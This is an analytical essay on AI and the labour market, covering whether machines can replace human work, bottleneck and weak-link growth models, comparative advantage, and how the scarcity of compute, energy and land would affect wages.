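Recent evidence on deciding is mixed. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the author told the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take up no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for people who sell equipment to parks and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments for the first issue. It decided a good deal from a very short instruction, although we don't know whether anyone will buy the newsletter. But in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi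 complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. If one leading model is noticeably better at this than another, it is probably a skill that developers can improve.

Machines can't take over one part of deciding, which is wanting something. If a couple want a kitchen with room for their piano, a designer can discover this but can't want it for them. But wanting a kitchen makes the couple customers, and it doesn't give them a job because nobody pays them for it.

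It is harder to tell whether AI could take over checking the work. Narayanan predicts that effort will move from building things to evaluating them, and that evaluation will resist automation. The AI judge overrated GPT-5.5 because it lacked the same software skills that the AI workers lacked. This failure supports his prediction, but it also suggests that AI judges will improve as AI workers do. The AI critic that reviewed drafts for the index already made the work better.

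Being accountable for work takes more than understanding it. Unlike a machine, an engineer can lose her licence or go to prison. This will remain a limit on machines only if the law and customers insist that an individual person be accountable. A company can be accountable for its machines, as a railway is for its trains, so accountability affects whether machines are adopted more than what they can do.

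### Which economists AI could replace

Jason Furman's account of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), shows how these requirements differ between jobs in the same workplace. The council has a staff of about 35, including roughly ten senior economists and ten junior staff. Furman held a junior post there under President Clinton and chaired it under President Obama. He estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did when he was chair.

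As a junior staffer, Furman tracked economic data, drafted reports and helped with speeches. He thinks AI directed by senior economists could easily do 95 per cent of that job. The other 5 per cent was accompanying his boss, Joseph Stiglitz, on trips and running errands such as finding him a new tie after he spilled something on his. As Chair, Furman mostly attended meetings, briefed the President, testified to Congress and gave speeches, and he says AI can't do those tasks.

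He thinks most junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House body, are probably safer from AI than more senior staff at the Council of Economic Advisers, because the junior staff spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions. He insists that the difference isn't one of talent or seniority. People whose work consists of reasoning at a computer are the most exposed, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if reasoning were the hardest thing to automate.

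His estimate is a personal judgement about his old workplace, and many of his friends and former colleagues disagreed with it. It is also about whether AI could reproduce the council's past work. He thinks two separate questions are more important: what such a body should do in future, and whether AI should replace its people even if it could.

I also question his reason for exempting the Chair. A machine can explain the economy clearly to a president and answer his questions. If the President would still be worse informed because the machine misreads what he is worried about, the machine can't do the job, and the coverage premise fails. If he would be just as well informed but wants to hear it from a person he trusts, coverage holds and the demand premise fails. Furman's list seems to mix the two kinds of obstacle. Building a coalition probably takes skills that machines don't have yet,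 while Congress may refuse to hear testimony from a machine, however good it is.

### Could AI keep itself going without people?

Cotra and Lee's debate about self-sufficient AI is also relevant to the coverage premise. To survive without people, machines would have to mine, build and repair things, which would severely test their physical skill and tacit knowledge. They would not have to do every job, though, since they wouldn't need services such as hairdressing. Cotra thinks machines will probably become self-sufficient within ten years, while Lee expects it to take much longer.

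Cotra and Lee disagree first about what is wrong with humanoid robots. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of them, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is the AI that controls them. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, because robot hands don't match human hands, which have many touch sensors and can pick things up without crushing them. He also worries about durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades.

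A recent result gives Cotra some support. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a two-armed robot, up from its predecessor's 27.6 per cent. It also beat most AI systems built specially to control robots. But the robot in RoboDojo is simulated, and simulated motors don't wear out, so the result has little bearing on Lee's worry.

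Lee also doubts that robots will spread quickly even once they work. Six years before the debate, he saw small robots delivering lunches on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere, but they still aren't. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Cotra asked whether we should extrapolate if production doubled every year. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, ten years of doubling would raise annual output to about 10 million, and reaching 100 million a year would take over three more years. Cotra's forecast therefore requires faster growth than that, or robots so capable that far fewer than 100 million would be enough.

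Lee imagined that everybody in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra and Lee discuss two ways AI could acquire such knowledge. Companies might already have trained AI to do the work because it was profitable, or AI might have become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

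Lee wasn't sure the profits would be large, since replacing the staff of a chip factory might not make it run much faster. Cotra answered that the money is in building more factories, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for the AI firms, isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. I think she has the better of this exchange. Lee's story removes all the teachers overnight, but in practice AI could spend years learning from them first. His point is stronger for the rest of the supply chain. A company has less reason to train a robot for one awkward job in a Chilean mine, or for threading cables through crawl spaces, and there are very many jobs like that. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do them. Lee expects firms to use cheaper, specialised robots for 95 to 99 per cent of the work and hire a person for the rest. (Whether production would then still depend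 on people is a question about the replacement premise.)

Evidence from the next few years could change both their minds. Lee would watch how many humanoid robots there are, what they can do, and especially how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. Cotra would like a graph of how robotic hands are improving, and a map of everything that goes into making and running AI, showing how many people each step needs. She guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. If that number fell steadily, her forecast would look more plausible.

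But Cotra and Lee would disagree on how to interpret some of the evidence. If specialised robots did more and more of the work while humanoids remained rare, Cotra would count it as progress towards self-sufficiency, while Lee would take it as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra also thinks superintelligent AI might develop tiny, partly biological machines instead, which people couldn't predict from the number of humanoid robots.

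Although Lee is the sceptic here, he sees only a 10 or 20 per cent chance that self-sufficient AI will never arrive. He mostly argues for a long delay. That still matters a lot to people working now, because his median estimate of fifty years is longer than most careers.

### Jobs nobody has invented yet

The sceptic can also point to past cases where automation did not reduce the number of workers. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that programming tools have repeatedly made software engineers several times more productive, and that the number of engineers has grown roughly 10,000-fold since the days of machine code. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. AI translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago, but the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable.

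In all these cases, machines did part of a job, and cheaper output gave people more of the remaining work to do. Under the coverage premise, no work remains that only people can do. So the examples are good evidence against assuming that machines that can do some of a job's tasks can do all of them, but they don't show what happens when machines can do everything an occupation involves.

New occupations are more promising for the sceptic, since nobody can train a machine for a job that doesn't exist, though people can't do the job when it first appears either. In the past, people learned new jobs in weeks or years, while engineers took much longer to build machines for them, if they ever managed to, and the new work employed people in the meantime.

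Suppose a new occupation appears every year and employs a million people until machines take it over. If that takes 40 years, such occupations will eventually employ 40 million people at any one time. If it takes two years, they will employ only 2 million, and new occupations would have to appear 20 times as fast to keep 40 million people employed. If machines learn each new job before people do, inventing more jobs won't help.

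Past job creation therefore supports the sceptic only if machines can't learn new jobs as fast as people do. For now they probably can't, since a new job has no records to train on and often no clear test of success. Narayanan's own example of growing work, evaluating AI, is such a job. But people have this advantage only while they are better than machines at learning on the job, and the history of job creation can't show that this will last.

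## Can production run without any human task?

Timothy B. Lee expects robots to do 95 to 99 per cent of the work of keeping AI running, and people to do the rest. Which work people do matters more than how much of it they do. If they only decorate the offices, the machines' owners will hardly notice when they stop, but if they have to readjust the machines, as the islanders do, all production will stop when they stop.

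The bottleneck objection to the replacement premise is that as long as one essential task needs people, that task limits output, however much work machines do elsewhere. Human pay then rises as machines multiply.

### Why pay can rise as machines multiply

Suppose production on the adjusters' island takes two kinds of work, building and adjusting. Machines do all the building and people do all the adjusting. How well extra building makes up for scarce adjusting depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which firms raise their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 per cent.

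If the elasticity is 0.5 and building becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to adjusting, firms use only about 5 per cent more building relative to adjusting, so a smaller share of their spending goes to building. If the elasticity is 2, they use about 20 per cent more, and a larger share of their spending goes to building. So when machine work gets cheaper, people's share of income rises if the elasticity is below 1 and falls if it is above 1.

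Let *B* be the amount of building, *A* the amount of adjusting and σ the elasticity. If both kinds of work carry equal weight, output *Y* is

*Y* = [½ × *B*^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × *A*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

At an elasticity of 0.5, this simplifies to *Y* = 2 / (1/*B* + 1/*A*), and at an elasticity of 2, it simplifies to *Y* = ((√*B* + √*A*)/2)².

With one unit of each kind of work, output is 1 and the adjusters receive half of it. The machines then multiply until they do 1,000 units of building, while people still do one unit of adjusting.

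At an elasticity of 0.5, output rises only to about 2, and no amount of building could raise it further. The wage rises from 0.5 to almost 2, and the labour share rises from 50 to 99.9 per cent. Building is now so plentiful that one more machine adds almost nothing to output, so its owner can charge almost nothing for it.

At an elasticity of 2, owners can compensate for badly adjusted machines by running more of them. The labour share falls to about 3 per cent, but output rises to about 266, so the wage rises to about 8. That is about four times what the adjusters earn when they are indispensable and receive 99.9 per cent of a much smaller output.

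Finally, suppose the machines learn to adjust. The island has 1,000 units of compute, and one unit of either task takes one unit of compute. Owners divide the work evenly between the two tasks, so output is about 500. A human adjuster now saves her employer one unit of compute, which can add 0.5 to output, so no one will pay her more than 0.5.

| Who can adjust | Elasticity | Machine work | Output | Wage | Labour share | Output if people stopped |
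|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| Only people | 0.5 | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 99.9% | 0 |
| Only people | 2 | 1,000 | 266 | 8 | 3% | 250 |
| People and machines | Any | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 500 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output is multiplied by 250 and the wage falls by three-quarters once machines can do the worker's task. The bottleneck objection describes the second row correctly, but the fourth row applies to the same worker as soon as machines gain that ability.

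In the third row, no machine can adjust anything, but output would fall by only 6 per cent if everybody stopped working. The replacement premise therefore holds even though the coverage premise fails. People earn 16 times what they earned at the start.

### What Restrepo's model adds

Restrepo extends the last row of the table to an economy with any number of tasks and skills. The two premises of his model are that AGI arrives and that the supply of compute, though finite at any moment, grows without limit. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of compute. Some work may still need so much compute that nobody uses AGI to do it.

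He calls work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it. His examples include feeding people, producing energy and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. He suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and perhaps even academic economics. He offers these only as illustrations, and judicial work looks like a doubtful one because a growing economy needs someone to enforce its contracts.

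By this definition, adjusting is a bottleneck on the island at both elasticities. With an elasticity of 0.5, output cannot pass 2 without more adjusting. With an elasticity of 2, output can keep growing, but an adjuster's value grows too. With a million units of building, her wage would be about 250.

In the model, machines eventually take over at least part of every bottleneck task. If people alone did an essential task, the value of one more unit of it would rise without limit as compute grew. The compute needed to replace a person stays finite, so at some point an employer would gain by using machines for that task too. Supplementary work may never become valuable enough for this to happen, so people may keep some of it.

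Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, output becomes additive in compute and labour. Previously, more machines made each adjuster more productive. Now a person whose job would take five units of compute contributes exactly as much as five more units of compute. If machines do some of every kind of work,

output = value of a unit of compute × (total compute + compute needed to replace everyone's work)

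On the island, this is 0.5 × (1,000 + 1), or 500.5. When people reserve some supplementary work for themselves, that work adds a separate amount, smaller than the value of the compute that would replace them.

As in the bookkeeper's case, wages cannot rise above the cost of the compute that would do the job. In jobs that people still do, though machines could, wages are below that cost, because employers would switch to machines if wages reached it. People keep these jobs because enough of them do the work to hold wages down. The work is therefore steady, but its pay cannot keep rising.

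The labour share goes to zero in this economy because the human part of the sum stays fixed while compute grows.

The actual world might take a while to get there. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations a second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. On those figures, the computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match 8 billion people, compute would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8 million-fold, which would take 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year. (The computer estimate is from 2023, and a job may need much more or much less compute than a brain uses, so these figures are extremely rough.)

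Growth also depends on research, which people currently do. Restrepo adds a version of the model in which machines can do science too. Without such machines, the size of the population limits the number of researchers and so the pace of discovery. With them, the long-run growth rate of output is the growth rate of compute multiplied by 1 + 1/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows by 20 per cent a year and β is 2, output grows by 30 per cent. Automating science speeds up growth, but the growth rate of output rises without limit only if the growth rate of compute does.

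He takes the growth of compute as given, which is a large assumption. In *Discussion*, a conference comment on his chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that the annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48 per cent in 1994–2004 to 8 per cent in 2008–2013. Graphics chips kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can compensate for a while. For language models, they had the same effect between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in compute, compared with a 45-fold gain from more efficient hardware. But Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian expect algorithms to reach limits as well.

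They also note that scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth no matter what machines can do. But if machines can mine those minerals, the bottleneck would not give people work, and the high price would go to whoever owns the mine. So slow growth alone is not evidence that production still needs people.

### Gradual and sudden transitions

How workers fare along the way depends on whether compute or know-how is scarcer. In a variant of the island example with an elasticity of 0.5, one unit of adjusting takes 100 units of compute, while one unit of building still takes one.

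If machines can do the adjusting from the start but there is little compute, owners use all of it for building. As compute grows from 1 unit to 10, the adjusters' wage climbs from 0.5 to about 1.65. At that point it becomes worthwhile to use some compute for adjusting, and the wage stays there however much compute is added. Restrepo calls this a compute-binding transition. In his version with many tasks, a group's pay may dip while machines take over its easier tasks, but it doesn't drop suddenly.

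In an algorithm-binding transition, compute is plentiful and employers are waiting for engineers to find a way to automate the task. Suppose the island already has 1,000 units of compute and the wage has reached 2 when somebody works out how to automate adjusting. The wage immediately falls to 1.65. It would have fallen to 0.5 if adjusting had taken only one unit of compute.

People whose tasks machines cannot yet do may earn large premiums during such a transition, then lose them once machines can also do the last task these workers could move to. High pay for bottleneck work is therefore a poor guide to how secure the work is, since pay may be highest just before it falls. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture in practice, because some tasks need a lot of compute and others need better algorithms.

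### Machines may not need to learn everything

Restrepo assumes that enough compute can do all valuable work. Thompson and colleagues doubt that it can do the work of professional athletes, because spectators partly value the human struggle. But they argue that his conclusion about growth does not need such a strong premise.

Their weaker definition of AGI requires machines to be able to do only a sufficient subset of tasks. They must be able to do each task in the subset with finite compute, and output must be able to grow without limit if the amount of work done on all those tasks grows without limit. For example, the economy might keep growing by producing more food, energy, medicine and machinery, even if only people played football.

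This makes the replacement premise easier to satisfy, since nobody has to show that a machine can do the last awkward job, but it also weakens what the premise implies about pay. The island at an elasticity of 2 meets the definition with building alone, since output there can grow forever without any more adjusting, yet the adjusters' wage also grows forever. The weaker definition therefore cannot replace full coverage in the argument about wages, because people could be unnecessary for production and still be paid extremely well.

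### The case for weak links

The case for bottlenecks draws on the economist William Baumol's observation that farming became vastly more productive but shrank as a share of the economy, while many services that improved slowly took a growing share. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) applies this to AI and suggests that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". IESE Business School's account of their work adds that machines could take over many jobs without changing the labour share.

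Charles Jones calls these hard-to-automate tasks weak links. The slides for his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) use radiologists as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training them, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the fact that they do much more than read scans. If machines take over three-quarters of the tasks in a job, its pay can rise because the remaining tasks become more valuable. Pay falls if machines take over all the tasks, which Jones expects to happen to Uber drivers.

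Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate how strongly weak links hold back a whole economy. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. In support, they cite estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, which should be higher than the elasticity between tasks. They also argue that an elasticity below 1 predicts that computers' share of income will fall as computers improve. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent.

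Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *s* of income, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

On the island, building initially earns half of all income, so at an elasticity of 0.5 the formula caps output at twice its starting level. Software is about 2 per cent of US output. Making software infinitely abundant would raise output by 2 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent at 0.3.

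Jones and Tonetti then suppose that productivity becomes infinite in half of all human work, roughly a third of the economy. At an elasticity of 0.3, the formula gives a gain of 19 per cent (they report 18). Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports the same 19 per cent gain from a later article by Charles Jones, in which cognitive labour makes up 50 per cent of inputs. With that share, the formula gives 19 per cent at an elasticity of 0.2.

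On Lee's figures, if machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for 95 per cent of income, and every task were essential, output would rise only about 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3. At 99 per cent it would rise about 7-fold. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people got better at their remaining tasks, and nearly all income would go to those people.

### Are the last human tasks essential?

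Historical data give the weak-links view some support. In the data that Jones and Tonetti use for US private business, the share of tasks done by machines rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, yet labour received 58 per cent of income. Better machines raised productivity mainly because firms used them for more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87 per cent of productivity growth since 1950 would have been lost if machines had improved as they did but taken over no new tasks.

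The 87 per cent figure is less certain than it looks. ChatGPT supplied the estimates of which tasks machines were doing in each decade, and the economists themselves call this measurement "heroic". Halving the assumed rate of automation lowers their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The history also shows firms removing one weak link after another, which gives little reassurance to people working at the next one.

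Jones and Tonetti simulate the future in two ways. If automation continues at its historical pace across business, annual growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, or 13 per cent in the later figures in Charles Jones's slides. Income then becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks remain human forever. (Nobody should take infinite income literally. It shows that the model has stopped describing a possible economy.)

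In the slower simulation, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether machines eventually learn every task or 3 per cent of tasks stay human forever. If that simulation is right, growth figures will not settle the dispute about the replacement premise within the lifetime of most people now working.

In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. The blog objects that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, which the last row of the island table confirms. It predicts robots that can do general work as well as a typical person around 2030, whereas the slower simulation implies the 2040s or later. It also notes that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

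For physical work, the historical pace may still be a reasonable guide. Anthropic found that robots each year master about 2 per cent of the physical work they previously could not do. This is close to the rate in the slower simulation, where machines take over 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Computer work is changing much faster, so the 2030 date depends mostly on robot hardware improving far more quickly than it has.

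A deeper problem is that Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential. They give examples of work that people seem likely to keep for several decades, including caring for a patient with dementia overnight, rewiring a renovated building and playing professional sport. In their model, production would stop if any one of these tasks went undone. But factories would keep running without professional football, even though many people would miss it.

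Rewiring is a better candidate for a bottleneck, since buildings need electricity. But builders could design new buildings so that robots can reach the cables, and the more electricians charged, the more worthwhile this would be. To show that a human task will permanently limit production, a sceptic has to show that production cannot be reorganised to avoid it, not just that machines are bad at it.

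### Who can use the bottleneck objection?

In both Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model and Restrepo's model, the labour share goes to zero when machines can do every task. If machines still can't do an essential task, people receive nearly all the income in the weak-links model, and one of Restrepo's premises is false. The forecasts differ on whether such a task exists and how long machines will be unable to do it.

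The bottleneck objection therefore works only if coverage leaves out an essential task. Full coverage includes the bottleneck work, so someone who grants it would have to defend human pay by rejecting the adoption or demand premise instead.

Even if machines can do every task, how far output would fall without people depends on how much compute there is. On the island where adjusting needs 100 units of compute, machines with only 10 units in total could carry on alone, but output would fall by 91 per cent if the adjusters left. It would fall by 9 per cent with 1,000 units, and by about 0.01 per cent with a million.

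## Comparative advantage, the cost of machines and the level of wages

Everyone might still have a job even in an economy whose output would hardly fall if people stopped working. Compute is limited, so whenever a machine does a job that a person could do, its owner gives up whatever else the machine could have produced. Optimists conclude that people will always have work worth paying for, even if machines are better at everything.

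The argument that people will still have work alongside AI relies on the principle of comparative advantage. The principle is sound, but it explains how work is divided between people and machines, without establishing whether people's wages will be enough to buy food.

### How a worse worker finds work

Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or provide 50 units of care, such as helping patients to wash and dress, and a person can write one report or provide 4 units of care.

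| | Reports per hour | Units of care per hour | Reports given up for each unit of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

The machine is better at both jobs. But each unit of care means 2 fewer reports when a machine provides it, and only a quarter of a report less when a person does. People therefore have a comparative advantage in care, and machines have one in reports.

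Now suppose there are many machines, and their owners use them for both jobs. A unit of care will then sell for 2 reports, because at any other price owners would move machines to the more profitable job until the price returned to that level. A person who provides 4 units of care an hour earns the equivalent of 8 reports, eight times what she could write herself in that time. A machine's owner gains by hiring her for anything less than 8 reports an hour, because an hour of her work frees 4.8 minutes of machine time, enough to produce 8 reports.

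Restrepo calls it a mistake to expect comparative advantage to produce a clean division of labour, with people doing all the care and machines all the reports. In the economist David Ricardo's original example of two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises, but the other may not. A much larger trading partner can make both goods and set their relative price, as the machines do here. This gives people the best price they could get, since care can never sell for more than 2 reports while machines can provide it. Machines therefore already do some of the care, and can do the rest if people ask for a wage of more than 8 reports an hour.

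### The optimists' case

The economics writer Noah Smith makes the best-known version of the optimistic argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published in 2024 and republished with clarifications in 2026. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that most people will still have well-paid jobs, many of them similar to today's.

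In his example, an hour-long appointment with an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value, while one with a human doctor produces $200. But the compute used for the AI appointment could produce $2,000 of value doing electrical engineering, which is $1,000 more. It therefore makes sense for the human doctor to see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at it.

People in the AI industry often tell Smith that he has failed to imagine how cheap compute will become. He replies that his argument holds however abundant it gets. As AI makes society richer, people spend more on the things AI does best, so diverting it from those uses becomes more expensive. He claims that this opportunity cost rises without limit. Restrepo's model doesn't support that claim, because the value of an additional unit of compute in the model eventually settles at a constant. But that constant is above zero, so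 Smith's basic point still holds.

The argument works only if something limits the number of machines without also limiting people, a condition that many readers of the 2024 post missed. A shortage of processors would meet it, since people can live without processors, but a shortage of energy would limit people too. Smith thinks processors are likely to be an important limit. The cost of building a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have barely changed, so something other than energy must be making compute expensive to produce.

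The economist Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, explains how prices would keep people employed. Let *w* be the hourly wage and *c* the price of an hour of machine time. If a person produces *p* units of something in an hour and a machine produces *m*, an employer saves money by hiring the person whenever

*w*/*p* < *c*/*m*

In the care example, a machine-hour is worth 100 reports, so the condition is *w*/4 < 100/50. Employers will therefore hire people for care at any wage below 8.

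Suppose machines then improve so much that people are too expensive for every task. Employers will want more compute and fewer workers, so *c* rises and *w* falls until people are again the cheaper choice for something. Running more AI agents doesn't prevent this, because the extra agents also need compute, which raises its price. Hendrickson adds that cheap labour gives firms a reason to invent new labour-intensive work.

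His explanation depends on wages falling relative to the price of compute, so it will not reassure people who are worried about wages. Hendrickson recognises this and writes that comparative advantage is "hardly something to hang one's hat on" if everybody is living at subsistence. Still, wages can fall relative to the price of compute and buy more bread than before. If compute becomes ten times as expensive while wages double and the price of bread stays the same, workers can buy twice as much bread.

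In 2025, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok made a historical case for optimism. Over the past three centuries, population growth, cities and better transport added tens or hundreds of millions of people to the labour market in which an ordinary worker competes. Many were better than the least skilled workers at every job, yet the pay of the least skilled rose a great deal. Tabarrok at first attributed this rise to comparative advantage, but later attributed most of it to better technology and more capital.

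### When people and machines need the same energy

Suppose energy is the only scarce input, and producing a day's food takes as much energy as running a machine for an hour. The food then costs 100 reports, because the machine could have produced that many with the same energy. The carer earns 80 reports for ten hours' work, which is not enough to buy the food.

Trade still benefits her, since she would have only 10 reports if she wrote them herself. It also benefits anyone who hires her for slightly less than 8 reports an hour, even though she can't afford food at that wage.

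Better machines can make the carer worse off. If a new model can write 200 reports or provide 100 units of care with the same energy, a unit of care still costs 2 reports and the carer still earns 8 reports an hour, but a day's food now costs 200 reports. Ten hours of work now buys 40 per cent of a day's food, down from 80 per cent. Hendrickson is right that someone who becomes ten times better at everything has the same comparative advantage as before. The carer also keeps her comparative advantage, even though her wage buys half as much food.

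If processors are scarce and energy is plentiful, the price of food need not follow the price of machine time. If a day's food cost 5 reports, the carer could buy 16 days' food with her pay for ten hours of care. Her skill and her hourly pay in reports are the same in both cases.

Smith accepts that competition for energy could impoverish people on a huge scale, and he gives two partial precedents. Agribusiness takes most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and growing crops for sale is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century. He expects governments to tax AI's owners or restrict its use of energy before anything similar happens with AI. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, a reply to his 2024 post, objects that this changes the argument, because economics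 no longer guarantees that people can earn a living and they have to rely on politics.

*On Comparative Advantage & AGI* also separates the question of who does what from the question of what they earn. It notes that about 20 per cent of people in Africa are undernourished and 78 per cent can't afford a healthy diet, although comparative advantage applies there as much as anywhere. (Machines didn't cause this poverty. The example shows only that nothing in a market ties wages to the price of food.)

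It seems too simple to suggest, as the post does, that disagreements about comparative advantage are almost always about what AI will be able to do. The carer faces equally capable machines whether energy or processors are scarce, but she starves in one case and lives comfortably in the other.

### When even free labour is too expensive

The common claim that comparative advantage guarantees everybody a job at some wage, however low, is true only if employing a person uses up nothing valuable apart from their time.

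The reply to Smith points out that hiring someone takes effort, because the employer has to find the right person, agree a price and explain the job. An AI might finish many jobs in less time than it takes to explain them. In the care example, an hour of human work saves 4.8 minutes of machine time. If a machine has to spend five minutes instructing the carer or checking her work for every hour she works, she isn't worth employing even if she works for nothing.

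Most jobs also need equipment or materials, and an AI may get more out of them than a person does. Suppose care has to take place in a treatment room that rents for 10 reports an hour. A machine provides 50 units of care in that hour, so the room adds 0.2 reports to the cost of each unit and raises the cost of four units from 8 reports to 8.8. A person takes the whole hour to provide four units, so the room alone costs 10 reports. To match the machine's cost, she would have to pay 1.2 reports an hour to work there.

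Some work needs very little equipment or supervision, and people could supervise one another. People might still do outdoor work with simple tools even if operating theatres and delivery vans were too valuable to entrust to anyone but a machine. But they could then use their comparative advantages only in a fairly narrow range of jobs, and crowding into those jobs would push down their pay.

Those jobs could also change quickly. Smith imagines that AI takes over medicine for ten years, until other uses of compute become so valuable that human doctors are needed again. By then medical schools would have declined, and there would be hardly any human doctors left to do the work in which they had a comparative advantage.

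### Barnett's argument from scarce land

Barnett argues that a machine that can do all human work has the same effect on wages as an extra worker. Billions of such machines could therefore lower wages, as a vast increase in population would, unless everything workers need increases too.

He uses a standard formula for output. With exponents chosen for illustration, it is

*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.6 × *K*^0.3

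Here *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is all labour by people and machines, and *K* is capital such as buildings, roads and tools. The exponents add up to 0.9. The remaining 0.1 belongs to land, which doesn't appear because its quantity never changes. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more unit of labour adds:

wage = 0.6 × *A* × *K*^0.3 / *L*^0.4

If machines multiply the supply of labour by 100 and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 84 per cent. Barnett thinks such a fall is possible because AI can multiply as fast as factories can make its hardware. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take an enormous effort.

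But AI can also build capital such as railways. If capital grows a hundredfold as well, each worker has as much of it as before, and the wage falls by only about 37 per cent. It still falls because 100 times as many workers share the same amount of land. If technology also improved by about 58 per cent, the wage would not fall.

The wage in this formula is an amount of goods in general. Someone who spends most of her pay on food or housing also needs to know how much land her wage could rent.

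| What changes | Wage in goods | Wage in land |
|---|---|---|
| Labour × 100 | −84% | −99% |
| Labour × 100, capital × 100 | −37% | −99% |
| Labour × 100, capital × 100, technology + 58% | No change | −99% |

The last column doesn't change because better technology raises wages and land rents in the same proportion. Labour receives 60 per cent of output, which 100 times as many workers now share, while land receives 10 per cent and the amount of land hasn't grown. An hour's wage therefore rents a hundredth as much land as before. Technology could still save the workers by making it possible to grow food on much less land, but raising output in general isn't enough. Barnett similarly imagines so many AIs that their owners buy up farmland for computers, until people can't earn enough to feed themselves.

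Wages measured in goods would collapse only if land mattered a lot in production. If technology did not improve and land's exponent were 0.1, labour and capital would have to grow ten-billion-fold to cut the wage by 90%. With an exponent of 0.3, they would have to grow only about 2,000-fold. Nobody knows what the exponent would be in an economy full of machines, and it need not stay constant.

Barnett expects technology to outpace growth in the number of AIs for a while, possibly for many years after AGI arrives, because more AIs will also invent more. Similarly, after the industrial revolution, innovation began to outpace population growth and wages rose above subsistence. He doubts that this can last forever. If productivity grew by only 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation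 slows, the scarcity of land and energy will push wages down again.

Before the industrial revolution, wages could fall only so far. When people couldn't afford to eat, some died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. Machines that can do all human work remove this limit. Their owners can keep running them as long as the work pays for energy and upkeep, which may cost much less than a person needs to live.

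He bases his odds that wages will fall below subsistence, 1 in 3 by 2045 and 2 in 3 by 2125, on these considerations rather than on the formula. His point about physical limits is hard to dispute, but a limit that technology must reach within 30,000 years is little help in predicting the next twenty. The 2045 forecast depends much more on whether AI multiplies faster than the capital it works with.

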